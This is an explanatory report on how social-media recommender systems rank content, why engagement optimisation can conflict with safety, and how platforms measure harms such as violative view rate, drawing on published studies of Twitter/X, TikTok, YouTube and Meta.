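# Engagement and Safety in Recommender Systems: The Revenue Trade-off and Delayed Rollouts

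## What does a recommender system optimise, and how does that earn money?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, or the accounts Instagram suggests following. Large services could hardly work without one. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) estimates that watching everything on YouTube would take more than 17,000 years, and reports that people missed 70 percent of the posts in their Instagram feeds before Instagram began ranking them.

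Most of the biggest social platforms are free to use and earn money by selling advertising, so their income depends on how many people come and how long they stay. These platforms tune and judge their recommenders mainly by engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. They also track safety metrics, which measure how often people see harmful content or have harmful experiences. A change to a recommender can improve engagement but worsen safety metrics, or the reverse.

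### How a platform assembles a feed

Designs differ, but large platforms follow much the same sequence of steps. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) contains a diagram of this sequence that later reports have reused. The first step is moderation, in which the platform removes items that break its rules. Billions of items may remain, far too many to examine closely for each user.

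The next step, candidate generation, therefore uses methods that need little computation to pick out items that might interest the user. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the UK regulator Ofcom, describes the two traditional methods. Collaborative filtering finds people with similar tastes and fetches what they engaged with. Content-based systems fetch items similar to those the user engaged with before. Most platforms mix the two. X (formerly Twitter) draws roughly half its candidates from accounts the user follows and half from items that people with similar interests have engaged with, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert working group on recommender design.

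Machine learning models then predict how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or finish watching each candidate. The inputs, which engineers call signals, include the user's past behaviour, the item's topic and format, and circumstances such as the time of day. A platform can also predict things other than behaviour, such as how a user would answer a survey question about a post, or give the post a score for toxicity or likely spam that is the same for every viewer. These predictions and scores are called non-engagement signals.

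A formula called the value model combines the predictions into a single score for each item, and the system sorts the items by score. In the last step, re-ranking, the system adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding five posts in a row from one source. This step often serves engagement too. Moehring and colleagues note that a repetitive feed may hold attention in the short run but put people off over time. Platforms also filter out some items that their rules allow to stay online. Instagram, for example, treats certain sensationalist or misleading posts as ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement they attract.

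### The value model, with an example

In its simplest and most common form, the value model weights the predicted user actions and adds them up. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reproduce a formula from leaked TikTok documents:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(playtime) × E(playtime) + w(play) × P(play)

P is a predicted probability, and E(playtime) is the expected viewing time. Each w is a weight that sets how much the corresponding action counts.

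In an invented example, two posts compete for the top of one person's feed. The value model gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a long view 2.

| | Like | Comment | Long view | Score, comment weight 15 | Score, comment weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

Post A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.85. Post B scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.29 and ranks first, even though this person is more likely to like A and more likely to watch it at length. Comments supply 0.75 of B's 1.29 points. If staff cut the comment weight from 15 to 3, A would lead by 0.73 to 0.69 with the same posts and the same predictions. At a weight of 4, the posts tie at 0.74, and at any higher weight B leads.

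There are two good reasons to give comments a high weight. Few people write them, so with all three weights set to 1, comments would contribute only 0.01 to post A's total of 0.41. A long comment also takes time and thought, which makes it better evidence of interest than a reflexive tap. But people also comment on things they dislike, and a model that predicts only whether someone will comment cannot distinguish those comments from favourable ones.

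Milli and colleagues work out the best weights if the only aim is to rank first the item that the user would value more on reflection. In the simplest version of their model, where creators do not try to game the ranking, the best weight on an action is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the system's prediction of that action. Value-faithfulness is the gap between the user's chance of taking the action on the better item and on the worse one. Likes are more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on plenty of things they would never like. Variance is how much the prediction would change if engineers trained the system on a different sample of data. A value-faithful but rare action may therefore warrant only a modest weight, since the system has few examples to learn from.

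The rule is hard to apply because nobody directly observes what a user would value on reflection. Employees choose the weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, for example, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Some platforms now use a neural network instead of the fixed sum, but staff still choose the value of each type of past behaviour in order to train the network.

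Writers on the subject disagree about how far all this amounts to maximising engagement. Moehring and colleagues call it one of the most common approaches in the industry. They cite the platforms' own disclosures that Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch or otherwise respond, and that X optimises for likes, reposts and replies. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, say this is too simple. Facebook asks users whether a post was worth their time, YouTube asks them to rate videos from one to five stars, and both companies use the answers in ranking. The signals also differ between parts of the same app. Instagram's Stories favour close friends, its Explore page gives more weight to a post's general popularity, and Reels, its short videos, rely partly on surveys about what people find entertaining. Arcamona and colleagues say Instagram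 aims to give users value, not to keep them in the app as long as possible.

The description of the inputs is convincing, and nothing in *Better Feeds* contradicts it, but the inputs alone don't establish what a platform optimises. A platform can put survey answers into its value model and still keep or discard each version according to how much time people spend on the app.

### How a change gets from idea to release

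The outcome metric is the measure a platform uses to judge whether a proposed change succeeds. The platform uses it to guide its choice of a value model for all users, and that model then orders the posts for each user. TikTok's two key metrics, for instance, are retention (whether people come back) and time spent.

Suppose an engineer wants to cut the comment weight from 15 to 3, as in the example. The usual next step is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the changed version and compares them with users of the current one. Because users are assigned at random, the two groups should differ only by chance at the start. If time spent then falls by more than chance would explain in the group with the lower comment weight, the new weight is the likely cause.

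According to Howard and colleagues, a typical large platform monitors dozens or hundreds of measures, not just the outcome metric, and if a test pushes any of them past a preset threshold, staff may have to review the change before it can go ahead. A measure used this way is called a guardrail metric, and the platform can release a change only if it doesn't worsen that metric by more than a set amount.

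A safety metric can be the outcome metric, a guardrail or just a number on a dashboard. The best-known example is the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. YouTube calculates it by having human reviewers check a random sample of videos for violations, then working out what share of the sample's views went to the videos that broke the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a similar figure, called "prevalence", for each category of banned content. Other safety metrics use reports from users or surveys about what people have recently seen, and all these metrics take more work than counting clicks.

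Whether a change passes depends on which role each metric has. Suppose watch time is the outcome metric and the violative view rate is a guardrail that may rise by up to 2 percent. A change that adds watch time and raises the rate by 1 percent passes. If another change halves the rate but leaves watch time flat, the lower rate doesn't count in its favour, and if it reduces watch time, it fails unless someone with authority makes an exception. With the roles reversed, this second change would be a clear success as long as any loss of watch time stayed within its own limit.

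When a change passes, the platform releases it to all or nearly all users. It may keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version for months or years so that the company can measure long-run effects, which an ordinary test can easily miss. For example, people may watch more in the first two weeks of a new ranking but tire of the app months later, and a two-week experiment would record only the gain.

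### From attention to revenue

Advertising revenue is the product of four quantities:

advertising revenue = users × time per user × ads shown per unit of time × price per ad

This is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything by itself, but it shows where a ranking change can affect revenue. Ranking affects time per user most directly, and a short A/B test can detect the change. The number of users responds more slowly, as people form a habit or gradually leave. The company sets the ad load, or the number of ads shown per unit of time, separately and can keep it fixed while changing the ranking.

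The price per ad depends on what advertisers will pay, and ranking affects it indirectly. More engagement gives the platform more data on each person, and Moehring and colleagues point out that better data improves ad targeting, which adds to the incentive to maximise engagement. But advertisers do not want their ads to appear beside harmful content, so a safer feed could in principle also raise the price.

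Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The company does not report all four terms, but it does report ad impressions, which are the first three multiplied together. In the second quarter, Meta (2026) recorded 14 percent more impressions than a year before, at an average price 12 percent higher. Together, these increases imply growth of about 28 percent (1.14 × 1.12), close to the 27 percent rise in advertising revenue; rounding can account for the difference. Susan Li, the finance chief, attributed the extra impressions to growth in engagement and users and to adjustments to ad load, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

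About 3.60 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps on an average day that June. The quarter's $59.4 billion of advertising revenue comes to roughly 18 cents per person per day. A ranking change that cut time per user by 1 percent, and left the other terms as they were, would have reduced that revenue by nearly $600 million over the quarter. In practice, the other terms would probably shift a little, because advertisers might bid more for scarcer space or the company might raise the ad load to make up the difference. The $600 million figure therefore shows only why a company of this size cares about fractions of a percent.

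### Growth teams and safety teams

Different teams usually handle engagement and safety. Growth and product teams own the feed and the models that predict user actions. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward these teams for short-term gains in usage, much as investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. Safety teams, which many firms call "integrity" or "trust and safety", write and enforce the content rules. They use classifiers that estimate how likely an item is to break a rule, and their goals include lowering the violative view rate.

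The experts whom Howard and colleagues interviewed saw a practical difficulty in this division of labour. Moderation systems and the people who run them are normally responsible for finding illegal content, and they act before ranking starts, so any illegal post that a recommender promotes is one the existing classifiers missed. To measure how much illegal content the ranking spreads, the platform needs a better way to detect it than those classifiers, such as a slower and more accurate classifier, a user survey or reports from outside groups.

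The two sets of models can also be combined in the feed's ranking. A safety team may ask for a term in the value model that lowers the score of posts likely to cause harm, or for a lower weight on an action that such posts tend to attract. Either change goes through an A/B test, like any other ranking change. If the test's outcome metric is engagement, the safety team has to justify its proposal by a metric that the team was not set up to improve.

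## Why can a more engaging feed be a less safe one?

Some kinds of harmful post draw more clicks, comments and watch time than ordinary posts, so a value model built on those actions ranks them higher. Creators then make more of whatever the ranking rewards. Removing these harmful posts can lower engagement, which makes a safety team's proposals harder to defend by that metric. People also scroll past the point where they would like to stop, and the platform counts the extra time as a gain.

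### When harmful posts draw more engagement

Suppose 1,000 posts are available for one person's feed, 50 of them are harmful, and the feed shows the 100 with the highest predicted engagement. If harmful posts were as engaging as the rest, about 5 would get in. If a harmful post were twice as likely as a harmless one to reach the top 100, 9 or 10 would get in. The harmful share of the feed would nearly double, even if nobody at the platform wanted more harmful posts and every prediction was accurate.

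Cunningham (2023) makes this argument in general terms in *Ranking by Engagement*, a note written at the Integrity Institute, a network of people who work on platform safety. The note uses covariance, a measure of how far two properties rise and fall together. It distinguishes engagement with a single post from long-run retention. It also divides problem content into low-quality content, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, and sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics.

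Take quality first. Suppose that engagement and quality follow a joint normal distribution and that both scores are in standard deviations from the average available post. If the platform ranks by engagement alone, then

average quality of posts shown = γ × average engagement of posts shown

where γ is the covariance of engagement and quality. If the feed shows the most engaging tenth of posts, their average engagement is 1.75. With an invented γ of −0.3, their average quality is −0.53, so the feed is worse than a random selection would be.

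The platform can also rank by engagement plus some weight times quality. Each weight gives a different average engagement E and average quality Q. The best attainable pairs form a Pareto frontier, along which the platform can gain quality only by giving up engagement. Under these assumptions, the frontier is part of the ellipse E² − 2γEQ + Q² = (1 − γ²)k², where k is the highest attainable value of E, here 1.75.

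| Weight on quality | Average engagement | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.72 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

A weight of 0.2 gives up about 2 percent of engagement and recovers nearly two-thirds of the lost quality. Each further gain in quality requires giving up more engagement. If γ were strongly positive, the ellipse would be narrow and the choice of weight would hardly matter, because the engaging posts would mostly be the high-quality ones. A more accurate quality classifier stretches the ellipse, so the platform can get more quality for the same engagement.

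There is some evidence that γ was negative at Facebook. Cunningham cites a leaked 2019 analysis in which a company data scientist found that low-quality posts had significantly higher predicted engagement. It is unclear whether the analysis covered all available posts or only the ones users saw. If a platform penalises low-quality posts, only the most engaging of them reach users. Quality and engagement would then look negatively related among the posts users saw, even if they were unrelated across all available posts.

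### When people scroll longer than they want to

The covariance argument assumes that engagement is a fair record of what people like, and that harm is something separate. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption about engagement. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

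Their model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place, and its interests are the ones that count as the user's welfare. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the reflective self could get from spending the same time elsewhere.
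- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the next one starts whatever the reflective self wants. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session therefore has a stretch that the user wants and, possibly, a stretch of overstaying:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

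expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the reflective self stays away and the platform gets no session at all.

For example, suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the user doesn't open the app. Engagement peaks just before that, at 15 items, where the user's welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

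More time can also mean more welfare. Suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q to about 0.93. The session again lasts 14 items, but welfare is 7 instead of 1. An A/B test that recorded only session length could not distinguish the two changes.

In practice, content that grips people is often also more enjoyable. If each item's value rises by 0.4 × p in the example, some moreishness is good for the user. Welfare peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and the session lasts 11 items. Engagement keeps rising to about 18.6 items, where welfare is back to zero. A platform that keeps increasing engagement could therefore improve its product at first and then damage it.

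The platform in the model tries only to make its users happy, but it makes the wrong choices because it can observe only their behaviour. Advertising revenue gives a real platform another reason to prefer longer sessions.

The model optimistically assumes that users correctly predict how much they will overstay and quit when the app stops being worth it. Someone who underestimates their overstaying would keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results are consistent with the model, but they concern whole platforms and can't separate the effect of ranking from everything else people do there. The model is also more about wasted time than dangerous content, so it is relevant to safety metrics mainly where users report regret or compulsive use, or where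 the engaging posts are themselves upsetting.

### When creators make what the ranking rewards

Both arguments so far take the available posts as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators respond. In their model, two or more creators compete to be the one whose item the platform recommends. Each chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as sensational headlines or offensive wording. In the simplest version,

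engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + b

creator's cost = quality + c × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, b is the benefit from a basic item made with no effort, and c is less than 1, so tricks win engagement with less effort. Users refuse any item whose benefit to them is negative. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept.

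If all users have the same tolerance and b, the user's benefit from an item with no tricks or added quality, is positive, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than choosing at random from the acceptable items. For example, when tricks take no effort, competing creators keep adding them until the user is barely willing to look, so the user's benefit falls to zero. Under random recommendation, neither tricks nor quality improves a creator's chances, so creators add neither and the user still gets b. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for users.

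Tricks and quality also rise together, because a creator who adds more tricks must add quality too, or the user will reject the item. The model therefore predicts content such as a well-researched article with a lurid headline.

Immorlica and colleagues find that ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when users vary widely in their tolerance for tricks, because each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to put in effort. When all users are alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. But in that case, if tricks take more effort, the average quality of what people consume falls, because creators still need the tricks to win and have less effort left for quality.

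The ranking by quality in these comparisons is an ideal, since no platform can observe quality directly. The model also includes only harm to the viewer, so a post that its audience enjoys would count as a success even if it encouraged abuse of someone else. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, which is hardly realistic for clickbait.

Cunningham drops that last assumption in a small model of headlines. Honest publishers can print only true headlines, dishonest ones can print anything, and readers cannot tell which publishers are honest. Readers learn to distrust exciting headlines, but only as much as the share of false ones warrants. In equilibrium, all headlines below a certain level of appeal are true, because publishers gain nothing by lying about something dull. Above that level, the share of false headlines rises with appeal, reaching half at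 twice the threshold. A platform that ranks by clicks therefore favours headlines above the threshold, where all the false ones are.

### Anger and hostility on Twitter and X

Twitter was a good place to test engagement ranking because users could switch to a chronological feed of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent from the chronological feed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order. Since everyone rated both of their own feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

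| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

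If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68 percent of tweets in the chronological one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets, so readers' political bias probably doesn't explain them.

The most common defence of engagement ranking is that people engage with what they value. The last two rows support this for the feed as a whole, though only slightly. Cunningham similarly reports from industry experience that people return more often to engagement-ranked feeds than to chronological ones, and that their answers to most survey questions about posts correlate strongly with engagement. But for political tweets, which became much angrier under engagement ranking, users preferred the chronological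 selection.

Ranking a feed by what people say they want doesn't fully solve the safety problem either. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Cunningham reports similar disappointments at platforms, where users often rate misinformation as "informative".

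The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covers only two weeks. Later work on X, using other methods, had similar results. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to a fixed profile of age, politics and other traits, and browsed both the chronological and the ranked feed. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed and were 39 percent more common in the ranked feed. Polarising posts, which set one group against another in moral terms, made up 14 percent of the chronological feed and were 32 percent more common in the ranked feed.

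Within that average, toxic posts were 80 percent more common in the ranked feed for left-leaning accounts, with no significant change for right-leaning accounts. This would be unexpected if toxicity simply attracted everyone. Morosini and colleagues point out a weakness that also applies to the Twitter audit. Only the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so some of the difference may come from candidate generation rather than from how the value model orders posts.

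Immorlica and colleagues tested their prediction that tricks and quality rise together, using Milli and colleagues' ratings. They measured tricks by the anger of the tweet's author and quality by the number of likes, and found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is a weak test because likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets get more likes.

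It is less clear that these feeds change people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also contained 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no such effect, perhaps because people kept following the activists they had discovered through the ranked feed.

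Neither switch measurably changed how people felt about the opposing party or how satisfied they were with their lives. Readers in Milli and colleagues' study did think worse of their opponents, but they answered the survey immediately after each tweet. The effect may wear off, or seven weeks may be too short for such feelings to build up. Gauthier and colleagues mention another experiment in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down people's X feeds did affect how they felt about the other side.

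The conflict between engagement and exposure to angry, hostile politics is well documented on Twitter and X, but it does not extend to everything controversial. In Twitter's own experiment with about 2 million users, ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it amplified extreme groups, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Facebook's ranking seems to have reduced how much politics users saw. When researchers gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the political share of what they saw rose by 15 percent, according to Cunningham.

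### Clickbait and false news

Some harmful content repels people, though usually not at once. People click on a misleading headline and are then disappointed. Cunningham reports that in most experiments where Facebook demoted clickbait, copied posts and links to pages full of ads, people came back more in the long run. For this kind of content, safety conflicts with short-run engagement but not with the platform's interest in keeping its users.

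The same covariances explain why. With every score in standard deviations, the best estimate of how much a post contributes to retention is

[(ρₑ − γρ_q) × engagement + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × quality] / (1 − γ²)

where ρₑ and ρ_q are the covariances of retentiveness with engagement and with quality. Taking 0.5 and 0.2 as invented values, and γ = −0.3 as before, the weights come to 0.62 on engagement and 0.38 on quality. A platform that cared about nothing except return visits would still give quality more than half as much weight as engagement.

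Sensitive content is a harder case because, according to Cunningham, it tends to attract engagement, and demoting it often reduces retention as well. Running a longer experiment therefore does not remove the conflict between engagement and safety. Platforms demote sensitive content anyway, out of principle and because it causes trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press. Much of this account relies on Cunningham's knowledge of internal experiments, which companies seldom publish in full.

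False news falls somewhere between the two. It may disappoint readers who find out it is false, but many never do, and it often fits their political views. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, looked for the cause in X's ranking formula. They rebuilt the system from code X published in 2023 and simulated how tweets about the 2024 US election would spread. They classified tweets as low-credibility based on the websites the tweets linked to, without checking each claim.

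Low-credibility tweets differed from high-credibility ones in the kind of engagement they got, though not necessarily in the total. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement on low-credibility tweets and 46 percent on high-credibility ones. Quick reactions such as likes and reposts made up a larger share on the low-credibility tweets. X's formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. Because the formula adds everything up, 27 predicted likes could replace one predicted reply, and a tweet that hardly anyone would reply to could still rank high.

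Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, but many replies are insults. The advantage they find for false news is also relative to a hypothetical formula that would require some predicted replies before promoting a tweet. Their simulation gives a plausible reason why additive scores favor false news, but the effect of engagement ranking on the spread of false news remains unsettled.

### Self-harm, sexual content and young users

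The recent TikTok audits cover harms that matter most for children and test the objection that people see harmful content because they look for it. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. A script scrolled through the feed, pausing for about a second at most between scrolls, so the accounts gave TikTok little sign of interest. An AI model still classed between 23 and 49 percent of the videos as harmful, depending on country and age. The range was 24 to 28 percent for accounts with a stated age of 13.

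Searching for harmful topics raised the share of harmful videos to between 35 and 56 percent in the search results, and the share fell again when the accounts returned to scrolling. People who seek out such videos therefore find more of them, but the accounts were also shown many without searching.

These percentages are rough. The AI model's agreement with human reviewers was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the category "harmful" was broad. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest group in it for every country and age. More importantly, Saffari and Pierri had no comparison feed. A feed of random or merely recent TikTok videos might have contained just as many harmful ones.

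In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) varied user behavior. In January 2026 they ran 30 new accounts for a week, at 40 videos a day. All the accounts began with a search about mental health. Some then watched every video for about seven seconds and mental health videos for 25 seconds more, some skipped mental health videos, and some watched everything for the same short time. Mental health videos came to fill about 45 percent of the feed for accounts that watched them longer, 11 to 13 percent for those that skipped them, and 16 to 20 percent for those that watched all videos equally.

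User behaviour therefore explains much of the exposure, as the objection holds. But the only behaviour involved was staying on a video a little longer, which a distressed teenager may do without wanting a feed full of distress. What the accounts had searched for made little difference to the amount of exposure, but it did affect the mix of videos. Accounts that kept watching after a search such as "depression help" got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had searched for phrases expressing despair got the reverse. Both groups got some videos about suicide or self-harm. Because every account started with a search, the experiment can't show how many such videos an account would get without one.

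There is less evidence about YouTube and Instagram. Saffari and Pierri cite a 2025 audit by Eltaher and colleagues in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content more often than those registered to 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Milli and colleagues describe studies which found that people often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many researchers had earlier suspected that recommendations drew them there. Children's exposure to sexual and self-harm content is well documented, but none of these audits compares the feed with one ranked in some other way, so it is still unknown how much of that exposure engagement ranking causes.

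## Why is safety harder to measure than engagement?

Apps automatically log every user's clicks and watch time, but someone has to judge which posts are harmful. Many serious harms also affect few users, and some take months to develop. Platforms such as TikTok and X can rank their feeds differently and compare the results, which outside researchers cannot make them do, but they can find out how much harmful content their ranking adds only if they can measure that content.

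### Observation, experiment and self-report

Howard and colleagues sort methods for evaluating recommenders into three types. Observation collects data on what people see in normal use, experimentation changes something and compares the outcomes, and self-report asks users what they have seen. Observation and self-report can show how much harmful content people see, but showing how much of that exposure a particular ranking causes usually takes an experiment.

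The research team scored each method from 1 to 10, drawing on published work and on interviews and workshops with 31 experts. Insight is how much a platform would learn about its recommender, and validity is how accurately the method measures what it is meant to. High scores for resources and cost mean a method is demanding.

| Method | Insight | Validity | Resources needed | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
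| Prevalence, such as violative view rate | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| User reports | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Surveys at random moments | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulated accounts | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | 4 |
| A/B tests | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 |

These are judgements, and the team advises readers to look only at the broad pattern. The A/B test ranks best for insight and validity, but it needs one of the other methods to supply a measure of safety.

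### Violative view rate

YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, is the best-documented safety metric. It leaves out spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how the company calculates it.

YouTube samples about 4,000 views each day. Because it samples views rather than videos, a widely watched video is more likely to be picked than an obscure one. A classifier has already scored most videos from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to break a rule. YouTube sorts views into four bands by this score, with a fifth group for videos not yet scored, such as very recent uploads. It samples the riskier bands more heavily because extra reviews reduce the uncertainty most there. In Barnett's illustration, the safest band has 80 percent of views but gets only about half of the reviews.

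Once reviewers have checked the sample, YouTube weights each band's result by the band's share of all views, so the heavier sampling of risky videos doesn't inflate the total. It also adjusts the sample sizes daily, using results from the previous 90 days.

For the first quarter of 2021, the rate was 0.18 percent, or about one view in 550, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett, an MIT statistician whom Google paid for the assessment, judged the sampling sound but did not check the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

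Even a perfectly accurate rate would leave out a good deal:

- **Severity.** A video of child sexual abuse counts the same as a minor violation. Howard and colleagues point out that such material may barely affect the rate because few people see it.
- **Length.** A view of any duration counts, so a one-second glance weighs as much as a full viewing.
- **Concentration.** If everyone watched 1,000 videos a month, a rate of 0.18 percent could mean that each person saw about two violating videos. It could also mean that one person in a hundred saw 180 and nobody else saw any.
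- **Harmful content that the rules allow.** Much of the angry politics and distressing material described earlier breaks no rule.

The rate also changes when a platform changes its rules. YouTube reports that tightening its gambling policy in early 2025 slightly raised the rate. A platform that relaxed its rules could report a lower rate even if people watched the same videos.

Some other published figures are weaker because they cover only the content a platform has caught. TikTok, for instance, has reported the percentage of removed videos that it took down before anyone saw them, which leaves out harmful videos it never found. Ofcom's *Evaluating online safety measures* (2024) gives the same warning about prevalence figures that rely on user reports or automatic detection, since poor detection makes these figures look better.

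### What users report, and what they remember

User reports are easy to collect. If people in the test group flag more posts than people in the control group, the new ranking may be showing them worse content. Staff at one platform told Howard and colleagues that they use reports this way, but that the evidence comes late because people have to see a post before they can report it.

Reports also depend on people taking the trouble to file them. A low number can mean that the feed is safe or that the reporting button is hard to find. Some users flag posts by people they want to silence, so Howard and colleagues trust reports from varied accounts over a long period more than a sudden burst. Reports per user can rise just because people spend more time in the app. People who enjoy a post that encourages abuse of someone else are unlikely to report it.

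Surveys can identify harms that neither the rules nor the reporting button cover. In experience sampling, the app shows users a short question, at regular or random times, about what they have just seen. In stimulated recall, researchers show people their own viewing history and ask about each item. Diaries give more detail but take so much effort that few people will keep one for long.

People forget, however, and can't report a harm they haven't recognised. Cunningham, for example, describes users rating misinformation as "informative". A survey inside the app also misses anyone who has left because of a bad experience.

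One advantage of surveys over counts of harmful views is that they can measure harm as well as exposure. Ofcom distinguishes the risk that a user will encounter harmful material from the harm that follows, such as lower wellbeing or giving up a useful service. Exposure is only a proxy for that harm, because not everyone who sees a harmful post suffers from it. Ofcom examined the metrics that online services publish or use internally and found that most were process metrics, such as the volume of content removed, which describe neither risk nor harm.

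### Simulated accounts

The TikTok and X audits described earlier used simulated accounts, which let outsiders see a feed without the platform's help. According to Howard and colleagues, these accounts are most useful for the first 10 to 20 interactions after someone joins. After that, the feed depends increasingly on the account's past behavior, and a script poorly imitates a person who gets bored, changes their mind or looks for something else. The accounts in the 2026 TikTok audit of mental health content each watched 280 videos, so its later results depend heavily on the script. Language models, which controlled the accounts in the X audit, may behave more realistically, but Howard and colleagues finished gathering evidence in January 2023, before such audits were common.

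Platforms can run larger simulations. Facebook built a system called WW, in which bots trained to imitate users interact with each other on the platform's real code, without contact with real users. This can reveal faults before release. But any simulation measures only what accounts are shown. It can't measure harms such as lost sleep or depression, because bots don't experience them.

### How many users a test needs

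Even with an accurate measure of harm, a platform may not have enough users to detect a change in it. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each of two equal groups:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the metric across users, and δ is the difference the test should be able to detect. A test of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of δ, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

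The number 16 follows from those two percentages. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 to keep false alarms at 5 percent and 0.84 to reach an 80 percent chance of detection. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds to 16σ²/δ².

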